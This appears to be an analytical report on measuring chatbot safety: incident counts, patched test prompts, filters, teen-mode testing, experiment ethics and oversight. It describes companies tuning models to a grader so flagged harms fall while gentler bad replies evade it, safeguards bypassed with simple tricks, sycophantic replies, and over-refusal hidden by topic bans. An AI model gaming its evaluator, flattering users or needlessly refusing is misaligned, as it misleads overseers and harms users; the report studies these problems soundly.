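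The company could learn more by surveying a random sample of everyone it assigned to each version, including people who have left. It would ask which chatbots they now use, whether they got help when they needed it, and how they are doing. Many people who have left won't answer, so the company should try harder to reach a random sample of those who don't.

For example, suppose the company invites 1,000 people from the treatment group and 400 reply, of whom 5% say they are worse off. It then offers payment to a random 100 of the 600 who didn't reply, and nearly all of them take part. If 15% of them say they are worse off, the estimate for the whole group is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 15%, or 11%, more than twice the 5% from the first replies alone. The company would need to do the same in the control group to estimate the effect of the change.

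An outside panel can follow people from one product to another. Researchers recruit the members and ask permission to collect their chat histories from every chatbot they use. For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), 36 undergraduates each received $10 for donating their full ChatGPT history, so they couldn't pick out flattering excerpts. But the study covered only one product, and tracking switching would require exports from several.

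Combining surveys with chat histories helps because people's descriptions of their own use can be incomplete. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), nearly half of the participants who didn't name companionship as their main use still described their relationship with the chatbot in companionship terms, so a survey that asked only about main use would have missed them.

Panels have selection effects too, since people with the most to hide are probably the least willing to share their chats. They are also too small to measure rare harms. If a harm affects 0.01% of users in a week, a panel of 10,000 people will contain about one case. A panel that size could still measure how many people switch products after a refusal, and whether those who switch become lonelier.

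To link these outcomes to a safety change, the researchers would need to know which version the company had assigned to each member. With the members' consent, the company could share only that information. The researchers could then compare all members assigned to the stricter version with all those assigned to the old one, including people who now use a rival chatbot.

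## Do fewer visible incidents mean safer behaviour?

Visible incidents are harmful or embarrassing cases that reach a company through complaints, the press or a lawsuit. They are an even more selective sample than ratings or forum posts. When a company changes its chatbot after a public failure and watches whether the complaints stop, the number of visible incidents can fall sharply even if the chatbot behaves almost as badly as before.

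### Four factors in one count

The number of visible incidents is a product:

visible incidents = conversations × rate of undesired responses × chance that someone notices × chance that they report it

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a month, and 0.1% of them contain an undesired response. Someone notices 1% of these cases, and 10% of the people who notice report what they saw. The chatbot then produces 100,000 undesired cases a month and the company hears about 100. Halving any one factor halves the count:

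| What changes | Undesired cases | Visible incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 100 |
| People use the chatbot half as much | 50,000 | 50 |
| The chatbot misbehaves half as often | 50,000 | 50 |
| Bad replies become half as easy to notice | 100,000 | 50 |
| People who notice report half as often | 100,000 | 50 |

The chatbot's replies are safer only if it misbehaves less often, but the company sees the same fall in all four cases.

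Growth in use can also cancel out a drop in the rate of undesired responses. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and the Youth AI Safety Institute cites OpenAI's claim of more than a billion by September 2026. That growth alone would raise visible incidents by about a quarter. If OpenAI had cut its rate of undesired responses by a fifth over the same period, the number of visible incidents would have stayed roughly the same.

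Some harms are especially hard to notice. In the earlier experiments on flattery, participants often mistook it for objective advice, and people who think they got good advice have no reason to report it. Reports can also rise after the company has fixed the problem, because a news story about a lawsuit may help families recognise harm they had dismissed.

Incidents also become public after a delay. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August, the month the company replaced GPT-4o as the default model. A company that counted lawsuits in the weeks after an update would mostly count failures of earlier versions.

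### A patch that removes most of the complaints

Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 undesired cases are of a recognisable kind, such as replies that openly give instructions for self-harm. These yield 90 reports. The other 90,000 are subtler, such as replies that play along with a delusion, and yield only 10. The company then releases a patch that removes 80% of the recognisable kind:

| Kind of case | Cases before | Cases after | Reports before | Reports after |
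|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable | 10,000 | 2,000 | 90 | 18 |
| Subtle | 90,000 | 90,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100,000 | 92,000 | 100 | 28 |

Reports fall by 72% but cases by only 8%, because a recognisable case was 81 times as likely to produce a report.

The company could also choose the wrong fix if it relied on reports. If it had prevented 10% of the subtle cases instead, it would have stopped 9,000 cases rather than 8,000, but reports would have fallen only from 100 to 99. The patch might still have been the better choice if the recognisable cases were more often fatal, so the company needs to know how severe each kind is as well as how common.

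Tests of chatbots on mental health have found a similar pattern. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with a Stanford laboratory and published the results in November 2025. The chatbots had improved on explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. But they still missed what the nonprofit called "breadcrumbs", signs of a crisis spread across several messages, and often looked for a physical explanation instead. Harrison Dupré, in *Fundamentally Unsafe*, quotes the finding that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations. OpenAI's return from HH to GG in April 2025 was another partial fix, because it removed the most absurd flattery but GG was still sycophantic.

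### Improving the count without the behaviour

The quickest way to reduce complaints is to fix the exact prompts that caused them. Suppose a model fails on 60 of 200 known bad prompts (30%) and on 30% of new prompts about the same subjects. After its developers train it on the known prompts, it fails on only 4 of them (2%) but still fails on 27% of new ones. A journalist who retries the prompt from last month's story will find that it no longer causes a failure, even though the model's behaviour on new prompts has barely improved.

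Safeguards can depend heavily on how a request is worded. In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a nonprofit, tested ChatGPT with simulated child users. It judged 41% of the replies harmful, and 82% when testers used simple tricks to get round the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

A company can also place a filter over an unchanged model. If the model writes 100 bad drafts per million conversations and the filter blocks 80, users see 20. Now suppose the next model writes 200 bad drafts and the company tightens the filter to block 90%. Users still see 20, so the number of visible incidents doesn't show that the model's own behaviour has become worse. That matters if the filter breaks, someone finds a way past it, or the company uses the model in a product without it.

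A company can also improve the numbers by tuning the model to the grader that measures success. Suppose a model gives 1,000 undesired responses and the grader flags 900. After the tuning, the grader flags only 90. But some bad replies now have a gentler tone that the grader doesn't flag, so the number it misses rises from 100 to 300. The measured fall is 90%, while the true fall, from 1,000 to 390, is 61%. OpenAI had the same problem with HH and thumbs ratings. A company can avoid it by measuring success with human reviewers or a grader that wasn't used in training.

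Refusing a whole topic will usually reduce incidents too. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT would start refusing teenagers' practical questions about weapons and security systems, including innocent-looking ones. Such a rule may be sensible for weapons, but once the policy bans the topic, refusing a harmless question about it no longer counts as a false refusal. The false-refusal rate can therefore stay flat while the chatbot turns away many more people. Loosening a policy can hide harm in the same way, because some replies that used to count as undesired no longer do. For a fair comparison, graders should judge both versions against the same written policy.

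### The case for filters and quick patches

Users interact with the model as part of a larger system that includes filters, instructions and account settings, so a filter that blocks a dangerous reply has prevented the harm. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes safety work at four stages, from choosing the data for a model's first training to monitoring use after release. A weakness at one stage matters less if a later stage catches the problems it causes.

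Filters and patches are also fast. Suppose 1,000 harmful replies reach users each week and a better model will take eight weeks to train. A filter that blocks 80% of them from the first day will stop 6,400 before the new model is ready. The patch in the earlier example prevented 8,000 cases, which is a large benefit even though 92,000 remained. Retraining also has risks, since HH was itself a retrained model.

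These are good reasons to use filters and patches, but they don't support every claim a company might make about the result. If the company has measured the replies that users receive, it can say that fewer harmful ones get through. To say that the model itself has become safer, it has to test the model without the filter. It can't establish either claim by counting complaints.

### What OpenAI missed in early 2025

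In early 2025 OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it didn't know how many disturbing conversations were taking place. Emails that Altman and other leaders received in March were one of the first warnings. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said they put this new behaviour "on our radar".

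The reporters later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. From a sample of conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week.

Comparing these numbers doesn't show what share of the harm the press missed. The reporters were looking for serious crises in which ChatGPT seemed to play a part, while OpenAI counted everyone with possible signs, including people who were already ill and got good answers from ChatGPT. Even so, nobody could have told from the 50 cases alone whether the problem affected hundreds of people or hundreds of thousands.

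OpenAI has since begun searching for conversations about suicide and self-harm. This raises the chance that someone notices a bad reply, so the company could find more cases each month even while its models improve.

### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

Testers who pose as users read every reply, so they don't depend on anyone else to notice or report a problem. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute used this approach on ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, classifiers, settings and interface features, rather than a separate model, and OpenAI turns it on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers. The institute therefore tested the whole system.

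The testers had run a set of prompts on ChatGPT in July and early August. After the launch, they confirmed that their accounts had teen mode and repeated the prompts on the same kinds of account. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all and published the results on 7 October. In some conversations they posed as teenagers with suicidal thoughts, eating disorders, psychosis or mania, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

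OpenAI had promised to alert parents in some high-risk situations. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) reports that testers talked about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, in some cases for up to an hour. The parent accounts received no alerts about these conversations. Across the whole test, parent accounts received four alerts, all for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

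OpenAI replied that the link between a teenager's account and a parent's takes several hours to activate, and that "the bulk of their testing" may have finished before then, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Tom Siegel, who leads the Institute, answered that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

The dispute matters because there were so few valid trials. If all 13 accounts were ready, receiving no alerts would put the 95% upper bound on the chance of an alert at about 21%. If only four were ready, the bound would be 53%, so alerts might work about half the time. The older accounts that produced four alerts had probably had more time to finish linking, so those alerts don't settle whether alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations, as the testers inferred. Testers could separate the two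 explanations by linking new accounts, waiting a few days without mentioning anything sensitive, and then starting a crisis conversation.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm later simulated crises and found that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all of them. This supports the earlier result, unless the Center's testers also started too soon after linking the accounts.

ChatGPT's replies to teenagers in crisis showed mixed results. On prompts that clinical reviewers had marked as needing a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before the launch and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%, though ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. After the launch, it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary. It also fell below the testers'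 95% threshold on three of the five most severe harms. The Youth AI Safety Institute sets the threshold that high because a missed crisis can be fatal.

Several of ChatGPT's protections worked. It refused explicit sexual roleplay and generally gave no instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Siegel told NPR that its answers in a crisis were generally shorter and better in substance. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch report that the teen mode had largely dropped the follow-up questions that keep people chatting. The mode still used other language that invited them to stay.

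On hotlines, *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its larger-scale data showed an increase in the resources displayed to users under 18 during the period. This could be true even if the testers are right. The number of hotlines displayed can rise while the share of crisis conversations that include one falls, for example if more teenagers use ChatGPT, more of them are in distress, or OpenAI identifies more accounts as belonging to minors. OpenAI would need to publish that share to answer the criticism.

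The testers' comparison has limits too. A fall from 33% to 23% could plausibly be due to chance if about 100 of their prompts called for a crisis resource, but it would be statistically significant with 200. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in August, so the new model may have caused some of the change. Because the testers chose the prompts, the failure rates don't measure how often real teenagers get a bad reply.

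They also tested whether ChatGPT could recognise a teenager on an account registered to an adult. Over a week, they sent about 1,000 prompts that hinted at or stated a young age, and no account switched to the teen mode. OpenAI told Fried that its system can take up to two weeks to switch an account and applies some weaker protections in the meantime. The test shows that a 13-year-old who repeatedly states their age can go a week without the full protections, though the system might have recognised them later.

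Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it has complete editorial independence. If OpenAI makes its alerts to parents more reliable, more of them will learn about their children's conversations, and some will complain. Visible incidents could then rise because the safeguard was working better.

### Detection rates and prevalence

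Social media companies faced this measurement problem years earlier. Facebook publishes a proactive detection rate, the share of the rule-breaking content it acts on that it found before any user reported it. For hate speech in late 2020, Facebook put this rate at about 97%. The rate leaves out posts that nobody found, so it doesn't show how much of all hate speech Facebook found.

Suppose a platform has 10,000 rule-breaking posts. Its software finds 950 and users report another 50, so the proactive rate (the share of detected posts that the software found) is 95%, even though 9,000 posts remain. If the platform then makes its report button harder to find and users report only 10, the rate rises to 99%, although the software has found nothing more and users see more rule-breaking posts.

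Prevalence avoids this problem because reviewers look at a random sample, including content that nobody has flagged. Facebook estimated that hate speech made up 7 or 8 of every 10,000 content views in the same period. But prevalence counts only content that breaks the company's rules and that its reviewers recognise as breaking them.

Surveys can pick up experiences that the rules or the reviewers miss. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, told the US Senate in 2023 about an internal Instagram survey in which 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Surveys are imperfect too, because people may misremember or disagree about what counts.

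A low prevalence and a high survey figure can both be correct, because prevalence is a share of views and the survey figure is a share of people. If 8 in 10,000 views contain hate speech, someone who sees 1,000 posts a week will see 0.8 hateful posts a week on average. If hateful posts are distributed at random across views, about 55% of such users will see at least one that week.

OpenAI's published counts are closer to a measure of how much abuse it detects than of how much occurs. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of child exploitation to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026, though OpenAI says several reports may concern the same user or piece of content. OpenAI also made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement about possible violence in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement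 referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no number of conversations for comparison. Either count could rise because of more abuse, more users or better detection.

### What incidents can and can't tell a company

Incidents are still one of the best ways to discover a kind of harm that nobody thought to measure. A grader reading a random sample will usually count only the problems listed in its instructions, and in March 2025 OpenAI had not written instructions for the conversations those emails described.

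An incident can also show how severe a harm is, because families, doctors or courts may reveal what happened after the conversation ended. Sometimes it also suggests the cause. After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A developer who learns this can start testing whole conversations instead of single replies.

The company can estimate how common the new kind of harm is by adding it to the graders' instructions and having them grade a random sample. It can then compare versions, ideally in an experiment.

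Testing the model with and without its filters shows where an improvement came from. Suppose the company runs 1,000 hard test conversations on each version and counts the harmful replies:

| Version | Filters off | Filters on |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 40 |
| New | 150 | 15 |

The new system is safer for users, but the model itself is less safe, so the company depends more on the filters and loosening them would be riskier than before. OpenAI already publishes test results for its models without filters, including the mental health tests in its October 2026 system card. Results from the same tests with the filters on would complete the comparison.

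The company also needs test cases that the developers have not seen. In the earlier example of patched prompts, the failure rate was 2% on known prompts and 27% on new ones, and only the second figure is much use for predicting what users will encounter. Once developers have used a case to fix the model, it becomes a known prompt, so someone has to keep writing new cases.

Outside evaluators with enough access are well placed to run their own unseen cases with the filters on and off. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

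### What will OpenAI's Community Safety Report count?

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. Rijo reports that it will cover violence, other community safety issues and "the effectiveness of our safeguards". It will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data".

OpenAI has not said which numbers that means. According to Rijo, it has not committed to publishing account bans, police referrals by country, the number of chats it ends automatically, or the error rate of its age prediction.

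Even if OpenAI published all the enforcement counts, readers couldn't tell from them whether the safeguards worked. Suppose the number of chats that ChatGPT ends for fixation on violence falls by half between two reports. Fewer people might be fixating on violence, the detector might be missing more of these chats, or users might have learned to phrase things differently. To distinguish between these explanations, OpenAI would need to estimate from a random sample how many such chats took place and what share of them the safeguards missed.

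On 30 October, OpenAI announced its new limits on violent content and said they would begin rolling out within weeks, so they will apply to only the last part of the six months covered by the first report. A single total would mix conversations from before and after the change. Monthly rates would separate the two periods, but without a control group they couldn't show that the new limits caused any difference.

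## When should a lab not wait for an experiment, and who should decide?

Testing OpenAI's new limits on violent content against a control group would leave some teenagers without those limits. Collins, in *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?*, asks whether it is right to withhold something that may help from people in a control group. But an untested chatbot safeguard can also do harm. For example, a standard crisis message might help one person and convince another that nobody will listen.

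### Equipoise and the cost of waiting

Medical researchers justify control groups by equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which arm of a trial is better. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that equipoise exists when informed experts disagree, even if an individual doctor prefers one arm. If individual doctors had to be undecided, few trials could start, since people who develop a treatment usually believe in it.

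The same goes for engineers who have built a filter. The uncertainty also has to be about users' overall welfare, not one metric. Experts may agree that a stricter self-harm filter stops more bad replies but disagree about whether it is better for users, because it also turns away more bereaved people. Equipoise can hold for some users and not others. If clinicians agree that the filter helps people with a suicide plan but are unsure about everyone else, the company can apply it to anyone who mentions a plan and randomise the rest.

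Suppose a harm affects 10,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users each week. A new safeguard will either prevent 5,000 of these cases a week or backfire and add 5,000. If it backfires, the company will notice and withdraw it after two weeks. The company could release it in three ways:

| Plan | Cases not prevented, if it works | Cases added, if it backfires |
|---|---|---|
| Test on 1% of users for two weeks, then launch | 9,900 | 100 |
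| Add a quarter of users each week | 7,500 | 3,750 |
| Launch at once, with a 0.5% holdout for 26 weeks | 650 | 9,950 |

If the company is 90% sure that the safeguard works, the expected harm is 1,580 cases from launching at once and 8,920 from testing first. At 50%, the two are almost equal, at 5,300 and 5,000. A control group is therefore easiest to justify when the company doesn't know whether the safeguard works. When it is fairly sure, most of the harm comes from making everyone wait for the test, and a small holdout adds little harm.

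The holdout puts the burden on a few people, who go without the safeguard for six months. In the staged rollout, nobody waits more than three weeks, and the worst outcome is milder than under either of the other plans. But a staged rollout works as an experiment only if the company randomises the order in which users get the safeguard. It also leaves no control group after the last stage, so it can't measure slow effects such as dependence.

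Stopping rules can limit the harm in either group. The sequential tests described earlier let a company stop if the treatment seems to be harming people. The control group needs similar protection if the treatment is clearly helping. A common rule in medicine is to stop early only if z passes about 3.3, which chance alone would produce less than once in 1,000 looks. If two equal groups have 12 cases in control and 5 in treatment after a week, z is 7/√17, or 1.7, and the test continues. If the counts reach 62 and 28, z is 3.6, and the company should give everyone the safeguard. It should expect a somewhat smaller benefit than the test found, because a trial is most likely to stop early when chance has made the treatment look better than it is.

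### Why people object to experiments

In 2014 Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published a study of whether emotions spread through Facebook. For one week in 2012, Facebook left some positive or negative posts out of the feeds of 689,003 people. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The effect was tiny, but many people were angry that Facebook had tried to alter users' moods without asking them.

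Facebook's defenders replied that the company already chose which posts people saw, with unknown effects on their moods. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people judge experiments more harshly than untested policies, in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, a hospital director wanted to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that the director had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, some that the director had posters put up in every room, and some that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other. Participants rated how appropriate the decision was from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.93 for the badge, 4.35 for the poster and 2.74 for the experiment.

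Many of people's reasons for objecting to the tests applied equally to the untested policies. In the four experiments where the researchers coded people's explanations, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% said this about a policy imposed on everyone. Another 24% objected to "playing with lives" or something similar. Healthcare workers reacted much as the public did.

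In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) offer a simpler explanation. If 30% of users object to a strict filter and a different 30% object to a loose one, 60% will object to a test that includes both, even if nobody minds experiments themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven scenarios from Meyer and colleagues and estimated that people rated the experiment about the same as their less-preferred policy (3.48 against 3.44). They also argue that the Facebook study drew criticism because it included something objectionable in itself.

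In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment lower than the policy they liked less. About a quarter objected to the experiment but to neither policy. But 37% ranked the experiment best, and 59% did so in a scenario about choosing between blood pressure drugs. So some people do dislike experiments as such, but a company may persuade many others by explaining why it doesn't know which version is better.

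These findings support testing two versions that the company could reasonably launch, but they don't excuse every experiment. Kramer and colleagues, for example, were studying how emotions spread, not choosing between two feeds to launch. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that platforms don't ask users to consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them about it. For deceptive or manipulative tests, it recommends a setting where researchers can get consent or explain the study afterwards. By the same reasoning, a company that wants to study dependence by making a chatbot more flattering should recruit volunteers, as OpenAI and MIT did for their trial of voices.

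### When to restrict first, fix first or test first

A lab should not wait for an experiment before adding filters against help with biological or chemical weapons. The case for these filters is based on a threat assessment, which covers who might attempt an attack, what they lack and whether the chatbot could supply it. Suppose a chatbot without a filter would contribute to one attack in every 10 billion conversations. A test with 100 million conversations in each group would almost certainly find no attacks in either, while the control group got dangerous answers. An experiment can measure only the filter's drawbacks, such as false refusals or answers from a weaker model. Those measurements can still help the lab choose the least disruptive of several filters that protect equally well.

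A bad threat assessment could last for years because an experiment is unlikely to contradict it. The company should write down the assumptions behind the assessment, have outsiders try to get past the filter, and set a date to review the assumptions and the filter.

Severity alone doesn't justify skipping the experiment, because a safety change can also do irreversible harm. A badly designed suicide filter could contribute to a death by refusing someone in crisis, whereas a weapons filter that wrongly refuses a chemist may only delay their work by a day. A threat assessment is enough to decide whether to block weapons instructions, but not how a chatbot should talk to someone who wants to die.

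If a harm is known and the company has a proven remedy, it should ship the remedy before running an experiment. OpenAI didn't need a new experiment to replace HH with the older GG. If OpenAI found that a bug was making its alerts to parents fail, it would be wrong to leave half of families with the bug to measure the difference. The company can still compare two versions of the remedy. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, generally requires doctors to test a new treatment against the best proven one. For a chatbot, that could mean giving both groups a crisis line number and randomising only the words around it.

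Better offline scores don't always prove that a remedy works, since OpenAI's tests on hard prompts predicted changes in live traffic little better than chance. Stronger evidence would be a confirmed bug, a large improvement on replayed conversations, or a good earlier experiment.

Experiments help most with uncertain tradeoffs, such as how warm a chatbot should be, how it should word a refusal, or how often it should suggest a break. People's intuitions about these are often wrong. Meyer and colleagues describe how the education company Pearson tested encouraging messages in its software. Students who didn't see them attempted more problems. News of the test drew criticism, though probably nobody would have minded if Pearson had given every student the messages without a test.

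Launching a change without testing it is also an experiment, but one without a control group. *Terracotta*, a paper on software for classroom research, makes this point about teachers who try something new on a whole class. The students face similar risks to those in a controlled experiment, but the teacher learns much less. In slides for a talk, Meyer (2019) argues that organisations with captive audiences often have an ethical obligation to experiment. Chatbot users can leave more easily than hospital patients, but they usually can't choose which version of a safeguard they get.

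How a company classifies a change can therefore decide whether it ships. A product team that dislikes a proven safeguard could call its effects uncertain and ask for another test. A safety team could call an ordinary question of tone a severe risk to avoid measuring the change's downsides. A company could also prevent the test itself, as Meta is alleged to have done.

### Safety tests and growth at Meta

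In a court filing in November 2025, school districts suing Meta and other social media companies alleged that Meta blocked tests of safety features that it feared might harm growth, and deliberately designed its youth safety features to be ineffective and rarely used (RNZ, 2025). If the first allegation is true, Meta's concern for growth kept it from finding out what the features would do.

The filing also describes Project Mercury, a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen on the effects of leaving Facebook. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that people who stopped using it for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. According to the filing, Meta ended the research and told staff that media coverage of the company had tainted the results. One employee insisted that the study showed a causal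 effect on how much people compared themselves with others. Another compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". He called Meta's safety work "broadly effective". The documents behind the filing were not public at the time, and Meta had asked the court to strike them.

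The objection to the method may have merit, since people who give up Facebook for a week know they have done so and may say they feel better because they expect to. But the usual response to a flawed study is to run a better one. The objection would also be easier to trust if Meta had written down before the study what result it would accept.

In December 2021, the day before Instagram head Adam Mosseri testified to Congress, Meta announced that in a test of a safety feature, more than 90% of teenagers who set its new reminders kept them on. SBS reports that only 1 or 2% of accounts had adopted the feature, and that Mosseri also admitted under questioning in court that Meta did not disclose this. He said that use had since risen significantly and that Meta later turned the safety features on by default in accounts for teenagers.

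A New Mexico jury, one of two that found against Meta in March 2026, decided that Meta had misled consumers about risks to children and ordered it to pay $375 million, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. Meta said it would appeal. Lee of the Associated Press reports that jurors considered whether Meta had failed to disclose what it knew about, among other things, how common content about teen suicide was. The state's lawyer argued that Meta "chose growth and engagement over children's safety", MLex reports. Meta's lawyer said the state had not proved its case.

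The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Neither verdict establishes the school districts' claim that Meta blocked safety tests.

### Who should have the final say?

One option is for the product team to weigh all the considerations and decide. It knows what users want and sees how false refusals hurt them. But it often has growth targets, as OpenAI's did in late 2025, which make it hard for the team to judge a safeguard that lowers use.

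A second arrangement gives a safety team a veto over launches, which could have stopped HH. But the people who hold the veto will probably get more blame for a death than for a million false refusals, so they may restrict too much. A veto also can't force the company to release a safeguard or run a test, so it would not have solved the problem alleged at Meta.

A company can instead bind its product and safety teams with written rules for how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. If a rule requires a chatbot to offer help to anyone who mentions a suicide plan, the product team can't drop that help to raise the return rate, and the safety team can't replace it with a refusal. If the rule is published, outsiders can also test whether the company follows it. But a written rule can't settle every new case, and the company can rewrite it.

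Who should decide depends on the kind of change. For weapons filters, the safety team should decide whether to restrict, and the product team should be able to demand a narrower filter that protects equally well. The safety team should be able to ship a proven remedy at once, and the product team can then argue for removing it. For changes to tone and friction, the product team can run the experiment, provided that it sets the margins in advance and can't overrule a serious objection on its own. OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches based on testers' doubts did not specify who would settle disputes over such objections.

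Medical trials often give this role to an independent committee that sees the results before the sponsor does. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board could fill this role. It couldn't review every update, but it could receive a record of each serious objection that managers overruled.

### What can outsiders require or see?

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which are those that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. During long conversations with users they know are minors, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. A company can therefore no longer withhold these reminders from a control group of known minors in California, though it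 can still test different wordings.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Like OpenAI's figures on hotlines, this count leaves out the crisis conversations in which the chatbot gave no referral. The law doesn't require companies to publish experiments.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask companies for more information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they measure, test and monitor their companion chatbots' negative effects before and after launch. This covers launch experiments fairly directly, but the orders were for a general study, and the companies' answers are not automatically public.

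In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

The state attorneys general suing OpenAI can seek its launch records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. But the process is slow, and the company can ask the court to keep documents sealed. Project Mercury took place in 2020, and the public learned of its findings in November 2025.

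OpenAI named four embedded assessors in November but has not announced that they may examine launch experiments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that their first assessments will cover models "during training and internal use". Apollo Research will investigate whether models subvert attempts to control them, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings.

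*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the closest thing to a review of safety metrics, a six-week project by Transluce that begins in early December. Transluce will review some of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. It can request further access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce has promised to report what it requested and what OpenAI declined, so it could ask for the launch experiments and make any refusal public. OpenAI can request redactions, but its board's safety committee will receive the full report.

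In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. This is a serious gap for launch decisions, because much of what is publicly known about HH came from employees, including the existence of a Slack channel about its sycophancy. OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

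Even a fuller programme might leave out experiments on users. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with public reports at least quarterly. It says they should cover, at a minimum, the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, security controls on those agents, and model alignment. These priorities make sense for preventing a loss of control over AI systems, but assessments limited to them wouldn't show whether a company had shipped a chatbot that made lonely people lonelier.

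Outside audits may eventually fill part of the gap. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits and endorsed the bill, argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An auditor judging launch decisions would need to see at least the plan written before each experiment, the counts in each group, and any objections that managers overruled.

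### Does disclosure discourage measurement?

A company that measures harm creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. If Meta had never run Project Mercury, the school districts would have had one less document to cite. Rules that force companies to disclose bad results could therefore discourage them from measuring harm. Meyer and colleagues similarly warn that when the public dislikes experiments, decision-makers may drop them or run them in secret.

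This is a serious objection to requiring disclosure only from companies that choose to measure. It is much weaker if every large chatbot company has to measure the same few harms, because no company could then avoid a bad result by not measuring. A regulator could require each company to estimate the prevalence of undesired self-harm responses from a random sample, and to report the estimate, with its confidence interval, for every major update.

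Not measuring a risk also gives a company less legal protection than it might seem to, because negligence law generally covers risks the company should have known about. The New Mexico case was partly about the gap between what Meta knew and what it told the public. A company can avoid such a gap by publishing its results.

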